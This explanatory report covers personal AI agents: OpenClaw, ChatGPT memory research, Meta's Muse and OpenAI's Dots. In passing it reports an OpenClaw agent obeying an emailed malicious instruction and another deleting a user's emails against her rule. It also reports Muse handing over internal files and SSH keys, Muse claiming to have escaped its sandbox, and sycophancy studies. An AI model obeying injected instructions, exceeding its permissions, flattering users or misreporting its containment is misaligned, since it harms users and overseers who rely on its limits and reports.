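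A correction that arrives in time helps only if the model changes what it is doing. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Users Change Their Mind*, using 165 tasks on five kinds of website, including a shop, a forum and a map. They rewrote each request so that it left something out, contained a mistake or included an unwanted detail. The agent started work on the faulty request and received the correction about 60% of the way through. A run counted as a success only if the result matched the corrected request.

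Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the six models, succeeded in about 55% of tasks when the user added a missing detail, compared with 13% when the user didn't. When the user corrected a mistake, it succeeded in about 54%, compared with 2% without the correction. Mistral-Large-3 succeeded in only about 23% with an added detail. Most successes came within ten actions of the correction, so an agent that hasn't adapted by then probably won't.

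In one task, the user asked an agent to compare walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University, then added partway through that the journey started from Randyland, an art museum in Pittsburgh. In the failed attempt, the agent left the old starting point in the map's "From" field and compared times for the wrong journey. In the successful one, it changed the field and had the map recalculate both routes. Zou and colleagues note that an agent may acknowledge the new information and still fail. "Got it" is therefore weak evidence that an agent has acted on a correction, and users do better to check the address in the form or the recipient in the draft.

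It is harder to tell how much of the failure comes from the interruption itself, because Zou and colleagues compared agents that received the correction only with agents that never did, not with agents that had the right request from the start. Some of these tasks may have been too difficult for the models even without the interruption. The success rates are also probably out of date, since much stronger models have replaced the 2025 models they tested.

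Zou and colleagues also did not test a plain order to stop. Their "retractions" withdrew only a detail of the request, and no correction invalidated work already done. Real corrections can be harder. If a user changes the date of a dinner after the agent has invited six people, the agent has to write to all six again. Yue's case called for something simpler, an immediate halt, which the software can provide without relying on the model to interpret the order.

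### Why OpenClaw stayed with enthusiasts

An early version of OpenClaw's quick-start guide promised a working assistant in five minutes, but Mona Sarantakos of Meta spent a weekend installing hers. The user typed a command in a terminal and scanned a code with the phone whose WhatsApp number the assistant would use. They started a second program and left it running, then wrote a short configuration file listing the phone numbers from which the agent would accept orders. They also needed a computer that stayed on and access to a language model.

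Making it secure took more work. ADM+S, an Australian research centre, warned that without a few adjustments OpenClaw exposed systems to public access. The researcher Matvey Kukuy emailed a malicious instruction to one OpenClaw agent, which acted on it at once. One of the project's maintainers warned that the software was far too dangerous for anyone who couldn't use a command line. Yue had far more relevant expertise than most users and still lost control of her agent, which suggests that being able to use a command line wasn't enough.

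In February 2026 the founder of ai.com promised a secure version of OpenClaw that required no technical skills, but Willison found that visitors could only reserve a username. Later that month Anthropic added scheduled tasks to Claude Cowork, so users no longer had to configure a timer. Willison pointed out that these tasks ran only while the user's computer was awake and the app was open. A missed task waited until the computer woke up. Checking an internet bill late does no harm, but a reminder to leave for the airport is useless if it waits until someone opens a laptop. An agent that runs on the company's servers avoids this problem, and the user doesn't have to keep a computer running at home.

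OpenClaw became easier to use too. Version 2.0, released on 30 August 2026, opens in a web browser and can use a ChatGPT or Claude subscription that the user already has. It leaves most settings until after the first conversation, when the user can change them by talking to the agent. According to Techzine's *Will OpenClaw regain relevance with the 2.0 release?*, what had once set OpenClaw apart was by then available everywhere. Meta launched Muse nine days after the release.

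## ChatGPT's memory: what changes when an assistant remembers its user

OpenClaw keeps what it has learned about its owner in text files that the owner can open and edit. ChatGPT also stores information about its users, but very little of it at their request. OpenAI has rebuilt this memory twice since 2024, and each time the software has made more of the decisions about what to keep.

### From saved notes to a running summary

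The 2024 version was a list of notes. Willison explains in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* that OpenAI gave the model a tool named "bio". Whatever the model wrote to this tool appeared in its context window in later conversations. Users could read the list in their settings and delete individual items.

The notes didn't change as time passed. In an example from OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a user mentions being in Singapore, flies home, and still gets Singapore restaurants when asking for takeaway. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that reads past chats and writes memories from them. The June 2026 version keeps a summary of the user and revises it, so after July a trip planned for that month is recorded as one the user took. Where OpenAI offers the option, users can switch back to the list of notes.

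According to OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions (guidance the user writes), files, and connected apps such as Gmail. It searches the user's history only when relevant details are likely to improve the answer.

The help page doesn't explain how ChatGPT determines relevance. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen et al., 2026) reports that many assistants put a fixed set of memories into the context window at the start of each conversation. A more selective system can use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. It compares the request's embedding with each memory's and adds only the memories that are similar enough.

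### A dinner booking six months later

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT for a lasagne recipe in March and mentions that they have coeliac disease, which means even a little gluten harms them. ChatGPT stores "avoids gluten". In September the user writes, "Book dinner for me and my sister on Friday," and doesn't mention food.

The software puts the stored line into the context window with the request. The model then searches for restaurants with gluten-free dishes near the user's home, picks one, and writes "one guest avoids gluten" in the booking form's comment box. OpenAI gives location and dietary preferences as examples of details ChatGPT may add to a restaurant search.

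Memory has saved the user some typing and perhaps a wasted evening, but the stored line left out why the user avoids gluten. A kitchen that boils gluten-free pasta in the same water as ordinary pasta may suit a guest who prefers to avoid gluten, but it can make someone with coeliac disease ill. The user should therefore read the comment before approving the booking.

It would also have been safer to tell ChatGPT in March to remember the disease. OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* recommends saved memories for anything ChatGPT should always keep in mind, because ChatGPT doesn't retain every detail of past chats.

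OpenAI's own tests suggest that ChatGPT's memory has become more reliable. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, recall of facts rose from 67.9% to 82.8% between 2025 and 2026, and following preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%. The test cases may be harder than an ordinary booking, but someone with coeliac disease could not rely on a system that falls short on more than a quarter of the preference tests. The scores also measure only whether ChatGPT uses what it has stored, which is easier to test than whether users benefit.

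### When the stored fact is out of date

Suppose the user has moved from Seattle to Portland. They never mentioned the move directly, but in July they asked how to set up electricity in a new Portland flat. If ChatGPT still treats Seattle as home, it will book a restaurant table three hours' drive away.

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, tested language models on 400 cases like this, in which a later remark makes an earlier fact obsolete without contradicting it. They placed both remarks in chat histories of up to 150,000 tokens. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2% of the questions correctly, but its results depended heavily on how the question was put:

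| Type of question | The remark updates the same fact | The remark affects a different fact |
|---|---|---|
| Asks directly whether the old fact still holds | 92% | 69% |
| Makes an ordinary request that depends on the current fact | 71% | 55% |
| Wrongly assumes the old fact | 30% | 14% |

The Portland flat belongs in the middle column. The last column covers cases like a user who cycles to work and later mentions a broken leg, which should change the answer to a question about commuting. People rarely give the wrong city when they book dinner, so the middle row is the best guide to everyday requests. Even in that row, the model often failed to apply a change that it could recognise when asked directly.

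Finding the newer remark wasn't enough either. LightMem, a memory program in the same test, retrieved it for about 68% of the ordinary requests, but 79% of the answers to those requests were wrong. Chao and colleagues therefore built a system that decides, as soon as new information arrives, which old memories to retire. With the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, it raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68%, although it still handled fewer than half of the ordinary requests correctly.

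Newer models probably do better. OpenAI reports that its score for staying current rose from 52.2% to 75.1% with the 2026 memory system, but it used a different test from Chao and colleagues, so the figures aren't comparable.

### When the software guesses wrongly or mixes contexts

A memory can also be wrong from the start. If the user asked for a gluten-free recipe because a friend was coming to dinner, the memory "avoids gluten" would describe the friend rather than the user. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar inference in real data. Someone asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana."

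Dash and colleagues examined 2,050 memories from ChatGPT users who had donated their data. They had another model compare each memory with what the user had written. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of the low ratings were unfair, because the information came from uploaded files that the rating model couldn't see. The 65 people with stored memories had an average of about 32 each, which at that rate would include about three doubtful ones.

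Even a correct memory can do harm when the assistant uses it in the wrong context. Suppose a user has asked ChatGPT for advice about losing their job and hasn't told their family. ChatGPT then writes to their sister to suggest a restaurant, and explains that it chose somewhere cheap because money may soon be tight.

Pulipaka and colleagues call this cross-domain leakage. They gave 18 models a question and a short list of memories, some from unrelated parts of the user's life. A model failed a case if any of its three answers used an irrelevant memory inappropriately. The median failure rate was 53%, ranging from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a version of Qwen3. Pulipaka and colleagues had searched for cases that make models fail, so these rates don't measure how often leakage happens in everyday use. They also tested only written answers, whereas an agent that sends messages could reveal the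 same details to other people.

Stricter selection reduces leakage but also removes useful memories. When Pulipaka and colleagues raised the similarity threshold for embeddings from 0 to 60%, leakage failures fell from 50% to 0%, but failures to use a relevant memory rose from 20% to 97%.

A better model can ease this trade-off. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 18% of the leakage cases and only 2% of the cases that required a memory. GPT-4o failed in slightly fewer of the leakage cases, 13%, but in 53% of the cases that required a memory.

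### Memory and agreement

An assistant that remembers someone may also be less likely to tell them they are wrong. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* with 38 US college students, who each sent a chatbot about 90 messages over two weeks. The researchers then condensed each student's conversations into a memory profile.

They gave five models ten personal dilemmas, adapted from posts on the website Reddit whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic, or too agreeable, if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. The changes below are in percentage points:

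| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with past conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |

For the first three models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the full conversations behind it, so the amount of information can't explain the effect. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect this instruction mattered more than the facts about the user. If so, a company could keep the memory and reduce the problem by rewriting the instruction. The result for GPT 5.1 also suggests that models can use memory without becoming more agreeable.

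Part of the effect was unrelated to the user. Conversations between other chatbots, with no personal details, made Llama 4 Scout more agreeable by 15 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 9.

The students also rated explanations of political topics. Past conversations moved these explanations closer to a student's own views only when the model could infer those views, and then by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. This shift is small, but a user who sees only the personalised version has no way to notice it.

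Pulipaka and colleagues found much higher rates of agreement in their test, with a median failure rate of 97% when a stored belief conflicted with an objective answer. GPT-5.2 did best, failing 59% of the time. These were also deliberately difficult cases, and one bad answer in three was enough to fail. Neither experiment included actions, so we don't know whether an agent with a memory profile is also quicker to carry out a bad plan.

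### Privacy, old labels and the cost of leaving

Memory saves work on long projects. In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, a diver asks what to buy for an underwater camera. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general checklist, and the diver has to check what fits. With memory, it names a part that fits the diver's camera and flash.

The privacy objection is that people don't choose most of what ChatGPT stores. Dash and colleagues found that users had explicitly requested only 4% of memories, and that only 25 of the 80 participants had ever made such a request. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found a similar share, 4.6%, in 7,051 memories from users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Both teams searched for words such as "remember" and so missed some requests, but too few to change the conclusion. Both studied the older list of notes, and the newer system depends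 even less on requests.

OpenAI's policy for the older system was that ChatGPT should not store sensitive details, such as health information, unless the user asked. Yet 35% of the participants in the study by Dash and colleagues had health information in memory. Zaman and Hoque report health disclosures in 41% of memories, but most of these were details such as age, gender or occupation. The count of stigmatised conditions, such as mental illness or drug use, is more informative, at 135 of the 7,051 memories. OpenAI's help page now warns that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it.

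Even if everything in a memory file was already in the user's chats, Garimella points out in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* that a short file is far easier to read than years of recipes, jokes and half-finished questions. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey* (2026), 32% of AI users said they had told a chatbot something they withheld from a person such as a friend, parent or doctor. DuckDuckGo sells privacy products, so it has an interest in the result. Prompt injection could also trick an agent into revealing stored details.

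An assistant with memory can also treat old information about a user as permanent. Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT had turned questions about passing symptoms into lasting traits, such as a "persistent dry cough". The same can happen with preferences. In OpenAI's Singapore demonstration, ChatGPT steers a traveller away from the city's famous food halls on the first night because the traveller dislikes eating alone at cramped tables. The answer gives this reason, so the traveller can object, which they couldn't do if an agent had silently left out the food halls and booked somewhere else.

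The more an assistant has stored, the more its user loses by moving to a rival. A new assistant would have to learn about the gluten, the sister and the move to Portland again. OpenAI reduces this loss by letting users download their conversation history. Participants in both audits donated these files, which included their saved memories. But a technical file containing years of chats is of little use to someone who wants their next assistant to know what they can't eat.

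Memories are plain text, so the user can also ask ChatGPT what it remembers, correct the answer and paste it into another assistant. This was easier with a list of separate notes than with a summary that omits some details and that the software keeps rewriting. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user asks for import and export, a version history, and a way to pin a memory to keep its exact wording. Pinning would have kept "coeliac disease" from turning into "avoids gluten".

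### What users can see and delete

ChatGPT users can read the memory summary and correct it. Below some answers, a Sources panel shows which chat, file or email contributed. OpenAI says that neither is complete. The controls also differ in what they remove:

| Control | Effect | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT brings the information up less | The original chat, file or email |
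| Delete a saved memory | ChatGPT stops using it to personalise answers | Mentions in past chats, and possibly a log for up to 30 days |
| Delete a chat | Removes the conversation | Any separate saved memory made from it |
| "Delete and turn off memory" | Deletes what the summary shows and stops personalisation | Past chats, which ChatGPT can learn from again if the user turns memory back on |
| Temporary chat | Creates no new memories | Existing memories, which ChatGPT may use unless the user chooses "Unpersonalized" at the start |

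To remove the gluten note completely, the user must delete the saved memory, the March chat and every other source that mentions it. Otherwise a restaurant's confirmation email in a connected Gmail account could bring it back.

In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked 146 people about 179 occasions when they had wanted an AI assistant to forget something. Some couldn't find the right control, and some did nothing because they didn't know what would work. Others deleted the information but still doubted it was gone. The survey included only people who had wanted something forgotten, so it doesn't measure how common the problem is.

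There is little evidence on how many people use these controls. The 4% of requests that Dash and colleagues counted includes requests to forget. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, 6 of the 38 students deleted a total of 14 messages, but they did so to keep them from the researchers. Zaman and Hoque found no stored memories for 291 of their 1,057 users. Some may have turned memory off, and others may never have said anything that ChatGPT saved.

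Users also want different kinds of control. In interviews for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), one user of an AI companion wanted it to ask before using a memory, while another preferred to mark memories as outdated. Asking every time would add to the questions that already tire users of personal agents.

Xu and colleagues built Fence, a system that uses rules set in advance to limit what an assistant remembers. By default, it keeps a whole conversation out of memory if any part touches on one of 15 kinds of information, including health, money and family. Users can change which kinds are protected. Fifteen people compared Fence with ordinary controls in sessions of about an hour and found it easier to use and more trustworthy. But they worked with invented scenarios and didn't experience the consequences of what the assistant failed to remember. Under the default settings, a user who mentioned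 having coeliac disease would have to mention it again in a conversation months later.

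## Meta's Muse: one conversation, with goals turned into plans

Muse, which Meta launched on 8 September 2026, uses what it remembers to save people from repeating details, such as that they avoid gluten, and to work toward their longer-term goals. Examples in Meta's launch announcement include selling a car for more money and adjusting a training plan as the rest of the user's life changes. Muse could do most of the work of selling a car, but a training plan still depends on the user doing the exercise.

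### A training plan, from wish to race day

Suppose a user types, "I want to get fit again." Meta says Muse first helps the person make a plan and coordinate their time, then moves the work forward on its own. The details below are invented to illustrate this.

**The plan.** Nobody can check progress toward "fit", because it has no date or measure. Muse therefore suggests a 10 km race in twelve weeks, with runs every Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday, and the user agrees. Muse needs to read the user's calendar to find free evenings, and it needs permission to change the calendar to add the runs.

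**Scheduled steps.** Every Sunday evening, a timed job starts the agent, which reads the coming week's calendar and schedules the three runs. Sheasha writes that each user's Muse has a computer in Meta's cloud that can handle both such jobs and "sub-agents", extra agents that each take on part of a task, so the Sunday job starts even if the user's phone is off.

**Background work.** On Wednesday, a Thursday work dinner appears in the user's calendar. Muse moves the run to Friday and tells the user. Meanwhile, a sub-agent compares local races and finds one that costs $45 to enter. Moving a run is easy to undo, but entering the race is a purchase, so Muse has to ask first.

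**Progress.** After two weeks, the user opens the goal and sees that they have completed five of six runs. To count completed runs accurately, Muse needs the user to report them or a connector to an app that recorded them, because a calendar entry shows only that a run was planned. SiliconANGLE includes health and fitness apps among the services Muse can use.

In week five the user misses all three runs. Muse could follow up by sending a reminder, making week six easier, or asking whether the race still makes sense. A reminder helps someone who forgot, but it is bad advice for someone with a sore knee. Muse can't tell from a calendar why the user missed the runs, so this is a good time to ask.

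Selling the car would follow the same steps, but Muse could write the advertisement, answer buyers and negotiate. The result is also easier to check, because a buyer either has paid or hasn't. If the goal is to "sell it for more", Muse needs to know the latest acceptable date as well as the lowest acceptable price. Waiting another month for an extra $300 may not be worth it if the owner pays $150 a month for insurance and needs the parking space now.

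Long plans also depend on the model staying on task. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced a more capable series of models in October and credited them with "Active Memory" and "Active Focus", which keep track of what matters to the user and what they want to accomplish. A better model may lose track of a goal such as a race less often, but it still can't account for a sore knee unless someone mentions it.

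### What Muse leaves out

The user in this example never chose a model, switched to an agent mode or set up a timed job. According to Polat, Muse's designers removed or hid the model selector, the switch between work and chat, typed commands, and technical terms such as "cron job" (a task that runs on a schedule). That leaves one main chat, with separate places for ideas, goals and the things Muse has made.

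Polat says he is still committed to ChatGPT but finds it clunky by comparison. He has to choose between ChatGPT and Codex, between chat and work, and between his own computer and the cloud, then pick a project and a reasoning level. He would rather have one chat that makes these choices in the background.

Beginners can't make many of these choices well. Someone who wants to get fit can decide which evenings to keep free, but has no basis for deciding how much reasoning a model needs to plan twelve weeks of running. A good simple interface keeps only the questions a beginner can answer well.

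Hiding the timed jobs makes Muse harder for users to oversee. A user who has never heard of timed jobs may not realise that one reads their calendar every Sunday, or that it might continue after the race. Muse can avoid the term "cron job" and still say, "I check your calendar every Sunday until 18 April. Stop?"

### A helper with its own computer

Polat thinks the most important thing Muse gave people was a clear idea of it as a personal helper with its own computer. People already know how to work with a helper. They describe the result they want, answer a few questions, and expect the helper to go away and come back. They also understand why a helper might need some access but shouldn't have all of it, such as a key to the house but not to the safe.

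Polat compares older software to a toolbox because the customer has to know which tool suits the job. An agent can choose its own tools, so he considers it natural to direct one through chat, the way people message a colleague. Meta follows the same idea by letting people talk to Muse in WhatsApp as well as in its own app.

This explains why people find Muse easy to understand, but its popularity may have other causes, such as its free tier and Meta's marketing. Muse also has a furry mascot and lets users design their own avatar, which Polat himself finds gimmicky. To isolate the effect of the "helper" idea, Meta would have to offer the same free agent to two groups, describing it as a helper to one and as a set of tools to the other.

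The comparison with a human helper can also mislead people about the computer Muse uses. Sheasha explains that Muse shares it with the user and that it stores the data and login details for every connected service, so it is less separate from the user's own affairs than a helper's computer sounds. The computer is in Meta's data centre. Meta said in September that by the end of the year it planned to release a version that encrypts everything on the machine with a key only the user holds.

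Muse has a real computer with its own files. In *I asked Meta's Muse for its filesystem*, James (2026) describes asking Muse to send an archive of every file it could see to his Google Drive. It sent 6.8 gigabytes, including internal documentation, memory files, logs of the agent's work and some SSH key files, which programs can use to log in to other computers. Users would not expect a personal agent to send them its internal files on request.

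### How a user keeps control

Muse users see the oversight features when they connect a service, when Muse is about to do something sensitive, and when they review what it has done.

The user first chooses which apps to connect and how much Muse may do in each. For the training plan, they could let Muse read and change the calendar but give it no access to email. Muse also allows permissions for a single task or a limited time, so if the user later wants it to arrange Saturday runs with a friend, they could let it write only to that friend, and only until the race.

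A separate program called Sentinel enforces these permissions. Muse runs in an isolated part of its computer, and anything it sends out has to pass through Sentinel, which Muse cannot override. When Muse tries to email the friend, Sentinel checks for a permission that covers the message. Sentinel can then allow the action, block it or send it to the user for approval, according to Axios. Muse can also log in to a website without seeing the password, because the software keeps login details outside the isolated part.

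Unlike the rule that Summer Yue gave OpenClaw, these permissions don't depend on what the model remembers. However, Meta's examples of actions that need confirmation are sending an email and making a purchase, while Yue's agent did its damage by deleting emails. It would be safer to check how Muse handles deletion before relying on it with a full inbox.

Software can easily check that a message is going to the right friend and that the permission hasn't expired, but it is harder to check that the message is about running and doesn't mention the user's health. Sentinel also can't ensure that a permitted action is sensible. If the user allows Muse to arrange Saturday runs, it may arrange one on the morning after a wedding.

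Finally, the user can open the activity log. The planned actions are more useful than the completed ones because the user can still stop them. If a message to the friend is scheduled for six o'clock, the user can cancel it until then. But the log grows quickly. If Muse checks the calendar once a day for twelve weeks, those checks alone add 84 entries, and few people will read them all. Users would catch more mistakes with a short list of upcoming actions that affect other people or cost money than with the full log.

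Users should trust the log more than what Muse says in the chat. In James's case, Muse said the archive was 2.86 gigabytes, but it was about 2.7 according to his notes. Muse also made an unverified claim in the chat about escaping from the isolated part of its computer.

These controls depend on the user being the one who gives the orders. Columbus (2026), in *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility*, reports that security researcher Patrick Wardle found in September that malicious software already running on someone's Mac could change a hidden setting in the Muse app and capture the token used to control the agent. Wardle used a compromised session to get the location of a linked iPhone in Barcelona. Meta fixed the app within a day by removing the setting.

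The attack needed a Mac already infected with malicious software, so most users were in no immediate danger. But it shows what a thief could gain from a personal agent, which has already connected the email, calendar and home controls that ordinary malicious software has to search for one at a time. Meta pays outside researchers up to $300,000 for reporting flaws, including up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user.

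### What reviewers found

Two reviewers found Muse easy to start using. Radochia (2026), in *I tried Meta Muse for a week*, liked that it doesn't open with an intimidating blank page, and felt no need to watch a video on how to write requests. Karissa Bell (2026), in *How to get started with Meta's new AI agent, Muse*, tested it for a few days and found there was very little to learn. Both are professional technology writers, so they are not typical beginners, although Radochia says he was slow to see the benefits of AI.

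They disagree more about what Muse is good for. In TechRadar's *I gave Muse access to my personal data*, Lance Ulanoff considers proactivity Muse's defining feature. Muse found an important email he had missed and drafted a reply, which the two edited together before Muse sent it. This is a good division of work, because Muse caught what he had overlooked and he could still check the reply, which he was best placed to do.

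Heer (2026), in *Muse Is What Meta Means by ‘Personal Superintelligence’*, found much less to hand over to Muse. His to-do list contains watering plants, cleaning, groceries and house repairs. Muse could perhaps phone someone to do the repairs, but that would cost much more than doing them himself. Automatic bill payments have existed for decades. The demonstrations he watched mostly involved buying things, which still needed his confirmation.

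Ulanoff and Heer can both be right, because Muse helps most with problems that involve email, calendars and websites, and some people have more of those than others. Goal tracking could also make it useful to someone like Heer by reminding him about the repairs and finding a free weekend for them, but he would still have to do them himself.

Jonathan Bell wrote the least favourable review, *Extended musings on Meta Muse* (2026), after two weeks of use. He describes a general view that Muse oversteps, intrudes on conversations, is extremely deferential and creates busywork around tasks that didn't exist before. He adds that it has little purpose without access to a person's inbox, calendar, messages, social media accounts and even some banking. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta's Muse AI surprises users* warns that agents may behave unexpectedly once they have that much access.

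Deference is a particular problem in an agent that turns goals into plans. If a user who has never run before wants to finish a marathon in six weeks, a deferential agent will draw up the plan when it should say that this is a bad idea.

### How many people keep using it

Columbus cites an estimate by Sensor Tower, which tracks apps, that Muse had 2.5 million downloads in its first 13 days. Azhar notes that Muse also became the most popular free iPhone app in the US. More than 10 million people had set up accounts by 21 October.

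Siegler (2026), in *Meta's Amusing Muse*, calls Muse a great product in a category with a poor history, but asks whether Meta can keep people using it. Downloads don't measure this, because they count anyone who tried Muse even once. The report that about a quarter of users open it every day is more informative, but it dates from November, when many of them were still new.

Daily use is also an odd measure for an agent that works in the background. Someone selling a car might hear from Muse twice a week and be delighted with it, while someone else might open it every day to fix its mistakes. More useful measures would be how many goals people still pursue after three months, how many they reach, and how many they abandon because the plan was wrong.

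### Does tracking a goal help people reach it?

There is good evidence that monitoring progress helps people reach their goals. In *Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?* (2016), Harkin, Webb and colleagues combined 138 experiments covering 19,951 participants. Each compared people prompted to monitor their progress with people who were not. Many of the goals concerned health, such as losing weight or giving up smoking.

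Prompting people to monitor their progress improved their results by 0.40 standard deviations. The average person in the monitoring group did better than about 66% of the comparison group, where 50% would mean no effect. That is a worthwhile gain for an intervention that takes little effort. The prompts increased how often people checked their progress by much more, 1.98 standard deviations, so a large increase in checking produced a moderate improvement in results.

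Monitoring worked better when people physically recorded their progress, and when they reported it or made it public. It mainly improved whatever people monitored. Tracking meals, for example, changed what people ate but didn't reliably change their weight. If Muse counts runs, the user will probably run more often, but may not become fitter in the way they had hoped.

In most of this research, people did at least part of the monitoring themselves. With Muse, a watch can record a run and a connector can pass the data to the agent, which can update the plan before the user has thought about it. Whether this automatic monitoring still helps the user depends on why monitoring works.

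If tracking helps people because they learn that they are behind, an agent can do it for them as long as it tells them. It may even do better than they would, since people often avoid looking at bad news and Muse checks automatically. But if the benefit comes from stopping to write down "missed Thursday" and thinking about why, automatic tracking removes the useful part. If an agent moves the missed run to Friday without telling them, people neither learn that they are behind nor stop to think about why.

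More data and less effort don't guarantee a better result. *Effect of Wearable Technology Combined With a Lifestyle Intervention on Long-term Weight Loss* (Jakicic et al., 2016) reports an experiment in which 471 young adults followed the same diet and exercise programme for six months. After that, one group recorded their diet and activity on a website, and the other received a wearable device that tracked activity, with its own website. After two years, the group with the device had lost 3.5 kg on average and the other group 5.9 kg. This doesn't prove that automatic tracking is harmful, because the device didn't replace all of the participants' own monitoring and the researchers couldn't establish why it did worse.

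Recent trials of AI coaching are more encouraging. In *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program* (2025), Mathioudakis and colleagues assigned 368 adults at high risk of diabetes to a programme led by human coaches or to an automated one, which used a phone app and a connected scale and sent personalised messages about weight, exercise and food. After a year, 31.7% of the people with the app and 31.9% of those with human coaches had met the trial's targets for weight, activity or blood sugar. Of the people assigned to the automated programme, 93% started it, compared with 83% of those assigned to human coaches.

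So software can handle the tracking and follow-up about as well as an established human-led programme. Participants still had to weigh themselves, however, and the messages kept reminding them of their weight, so the app supported their monitoring more than it replaced it.

*Bloom* (2025), by Jörke, Genç and colleagues, compared an exercise app with and without a language-model coach in a four-week trial of 54 people. Both groups became more active, and the share who met weekly exercise guidelines doubled, with no significant difference between the groups. The people with the AI coach enjoyed exercise more and believed more strongly in its benefits. These attitudes may help later, but four weeks is too short to tell. The trial was also too small to rule out a modest effect of the coach on activity. An ordinary plan with a progress display may provide much of the immediate benefit.

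None of these trials compares an agent that tracks progress silently with one that involves the user. A simple experiment could test this with three groups. The first would record their own runs, the second would receive an automatic weekly report, and the agent would adjust the third group's plans without telling them. Until someone runs that experiment, the safer design is for Muse to collect the numbers but ask the user to look at them. On Sunday it could say, "You ran once this week. What got in the way?" before it changes the plan.

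This concern applies much less to selling the car. The owner doesn't need to stay motivated while Muse answers buyers, so silent tracking does no harm until there is a decision to make.

### When the plan changes the wish

The user who wanted to get fit again now has a race, a timetable and a count of completed runs. Perhaps they wanted to climb the stairs without getting out of breath, or play football with their children. They agreed to the race because it was a reasonable suggestion, and twelve weeks later they judge themselves by whether they finished it.

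The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls a process like this "value capture" in his 2024 article of that name. People start with values that are rich and hard to put into words, then encounter a simplified version, often a number, and begin to let it guide them instead. Nguyen's examples include people who start using a fitness tracker for their health and end up chasing step counts.

The simplified goal can also change how an activity feels. Across six experiments in *The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification* (2016), Jordan Etkin found that measuring activities such as walking and reading led people to do more of them but could make them less enjoyable. Measurement drew people's attention to their output, so activities they had liked began to feel like work. Someone who wanted to get fit in order to enjoy life more might complete every planned run without enjoying life more.

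Meta's ambitions for Muse extend this problem beyond running. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI development, begins explaining why he is building Muse by claiming that most people "never say what they want". His examples, which Reece quotes, include opening a bakery, overcoming social anxiety, spending more time with family and finding a few moments of calm. Opening a bakery divides naturally into tasks such as finding premises, getting permits and buying an oven. But "more time with family" might become two dinners a week, and the agent would count a dinner even if everyone looked at their phones. A moment of calm might become a ten-minute appointment with a reminder, which could defeat its purpose.

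People who have never put a wish into words are also the least able to notice when a plan gets it wrong. Meta says Muse offers ideas unprompted, so it may even suggest the goal, in which case the user has no earlier wish of their own to compare it with. Meta also expects to earn fees from purchases, so it has a reason to prefer plans that include them.

The obvious reply is that the plan isn't binding, since the user can cancel the race, change the number of runs or delete the goal. Human coaches also turn vague wishes into plans, and we don't usually think this takes away their clients' freedom. People often discover what they want by trying something. A person who starts running for their health and comes to love racing has changed their goal, but nobody has wronged them.

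This reply works only if the user knows which parts of the plan were their idea. If the goal page shows "Run 10 km by 18 April", it looks as if they asked for exactly that. Showing their original words above it, "I want to get fit again", would remind them that the race was only one way to get fit. Muse would have to store those words exactly, because a summary can change their meaning, as when "coeliac disease" becomes "avoids gluten" or "get fit" becomes "run a race".

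Muse has to ask about the goal as well as the progress. A weekly message like "two runs left" doesn't ask whether the user still wants to race. Every few weeks, Muse could ask whether they feel fitter and whether running is still how they want to get fit. Dropping the race should be as easy as carrying on, with no lost streak or disappointed mascot. When the user changes the goal, every part of the plan has to change with it. If they switch to swimming, the Sunday job should stop booking runs, and the friend should hear that Saturday is off.

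The hardest condition to meet is that users still have a standard of their own to judge a plan by, since they can't revise it without one. Value capture weakens that standard. Someone who has come to care mainly about completed runs will see a full row of them and find nothing to revise. If users rarely edit their goals, that would therefore be weak evidence that the goals are right.

Meta could test this fairly easily. Muse could ask people to describe what they want in their own words before it suggests a plan. Three months later, it could show them that description and ask how much closer they are, without mentioning the plan's measure of progress. If people who completed their plans often said "not much", the plans would have replaced their original goals instead of helping them reach those goals.

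## OpenAI's Dots: access granted step by step

An agent's access can grow through small changes that each seem reasonable, just as a plan can drift from what the user first wanted. For example, a new OpenAI dot can access almost nothing that belongs to its user, and it asks for more access when a task requires it.

Granting a dot access step by step applies progressive disclosure to authority. Designers have long used the pattern for features, and so does OpenAI. AlternativeTo's *ChatGPT adds Dots to paid plans and refreshes mobile app* (2026) describes a new layout in which people pin the tabs they use and find other features under "More". The risks differ because someone who misses a useful feature can look for it later, but someone who connects their email and forgets about it has given the dot access to every message that arrives.

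OpenAI also released dots in stages. In *Dots opens up*, Ortiz (2026) asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, why only Pro subscribers had them at first. He said dots need a lot of computing power, and that a limited release would help OpenAI and its users learn how people use them. Keverenge reports that some Plus subscribers tested dots in November, before the rest began to get them in December.

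### From an empty computer to a full mailbox

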